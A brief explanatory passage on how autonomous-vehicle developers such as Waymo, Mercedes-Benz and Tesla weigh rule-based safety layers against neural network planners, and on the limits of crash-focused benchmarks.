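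Developers disagree mainly about how much authority to give the rules. Waymo and Mercedes-Benz both pair the network with a separate safety system, but Waymo's is partly AI, so it may reject some of the network's plans without a reason people can read. Tesla maintains that its method doesn't fit rule-based regulation. Benchmark results favour combining rules with a neural network, but the benchmarks measure progress and collisions. A company could add a safety layer that greatly reduces crashes and still leave the network to decide how much room to give a cyclist.
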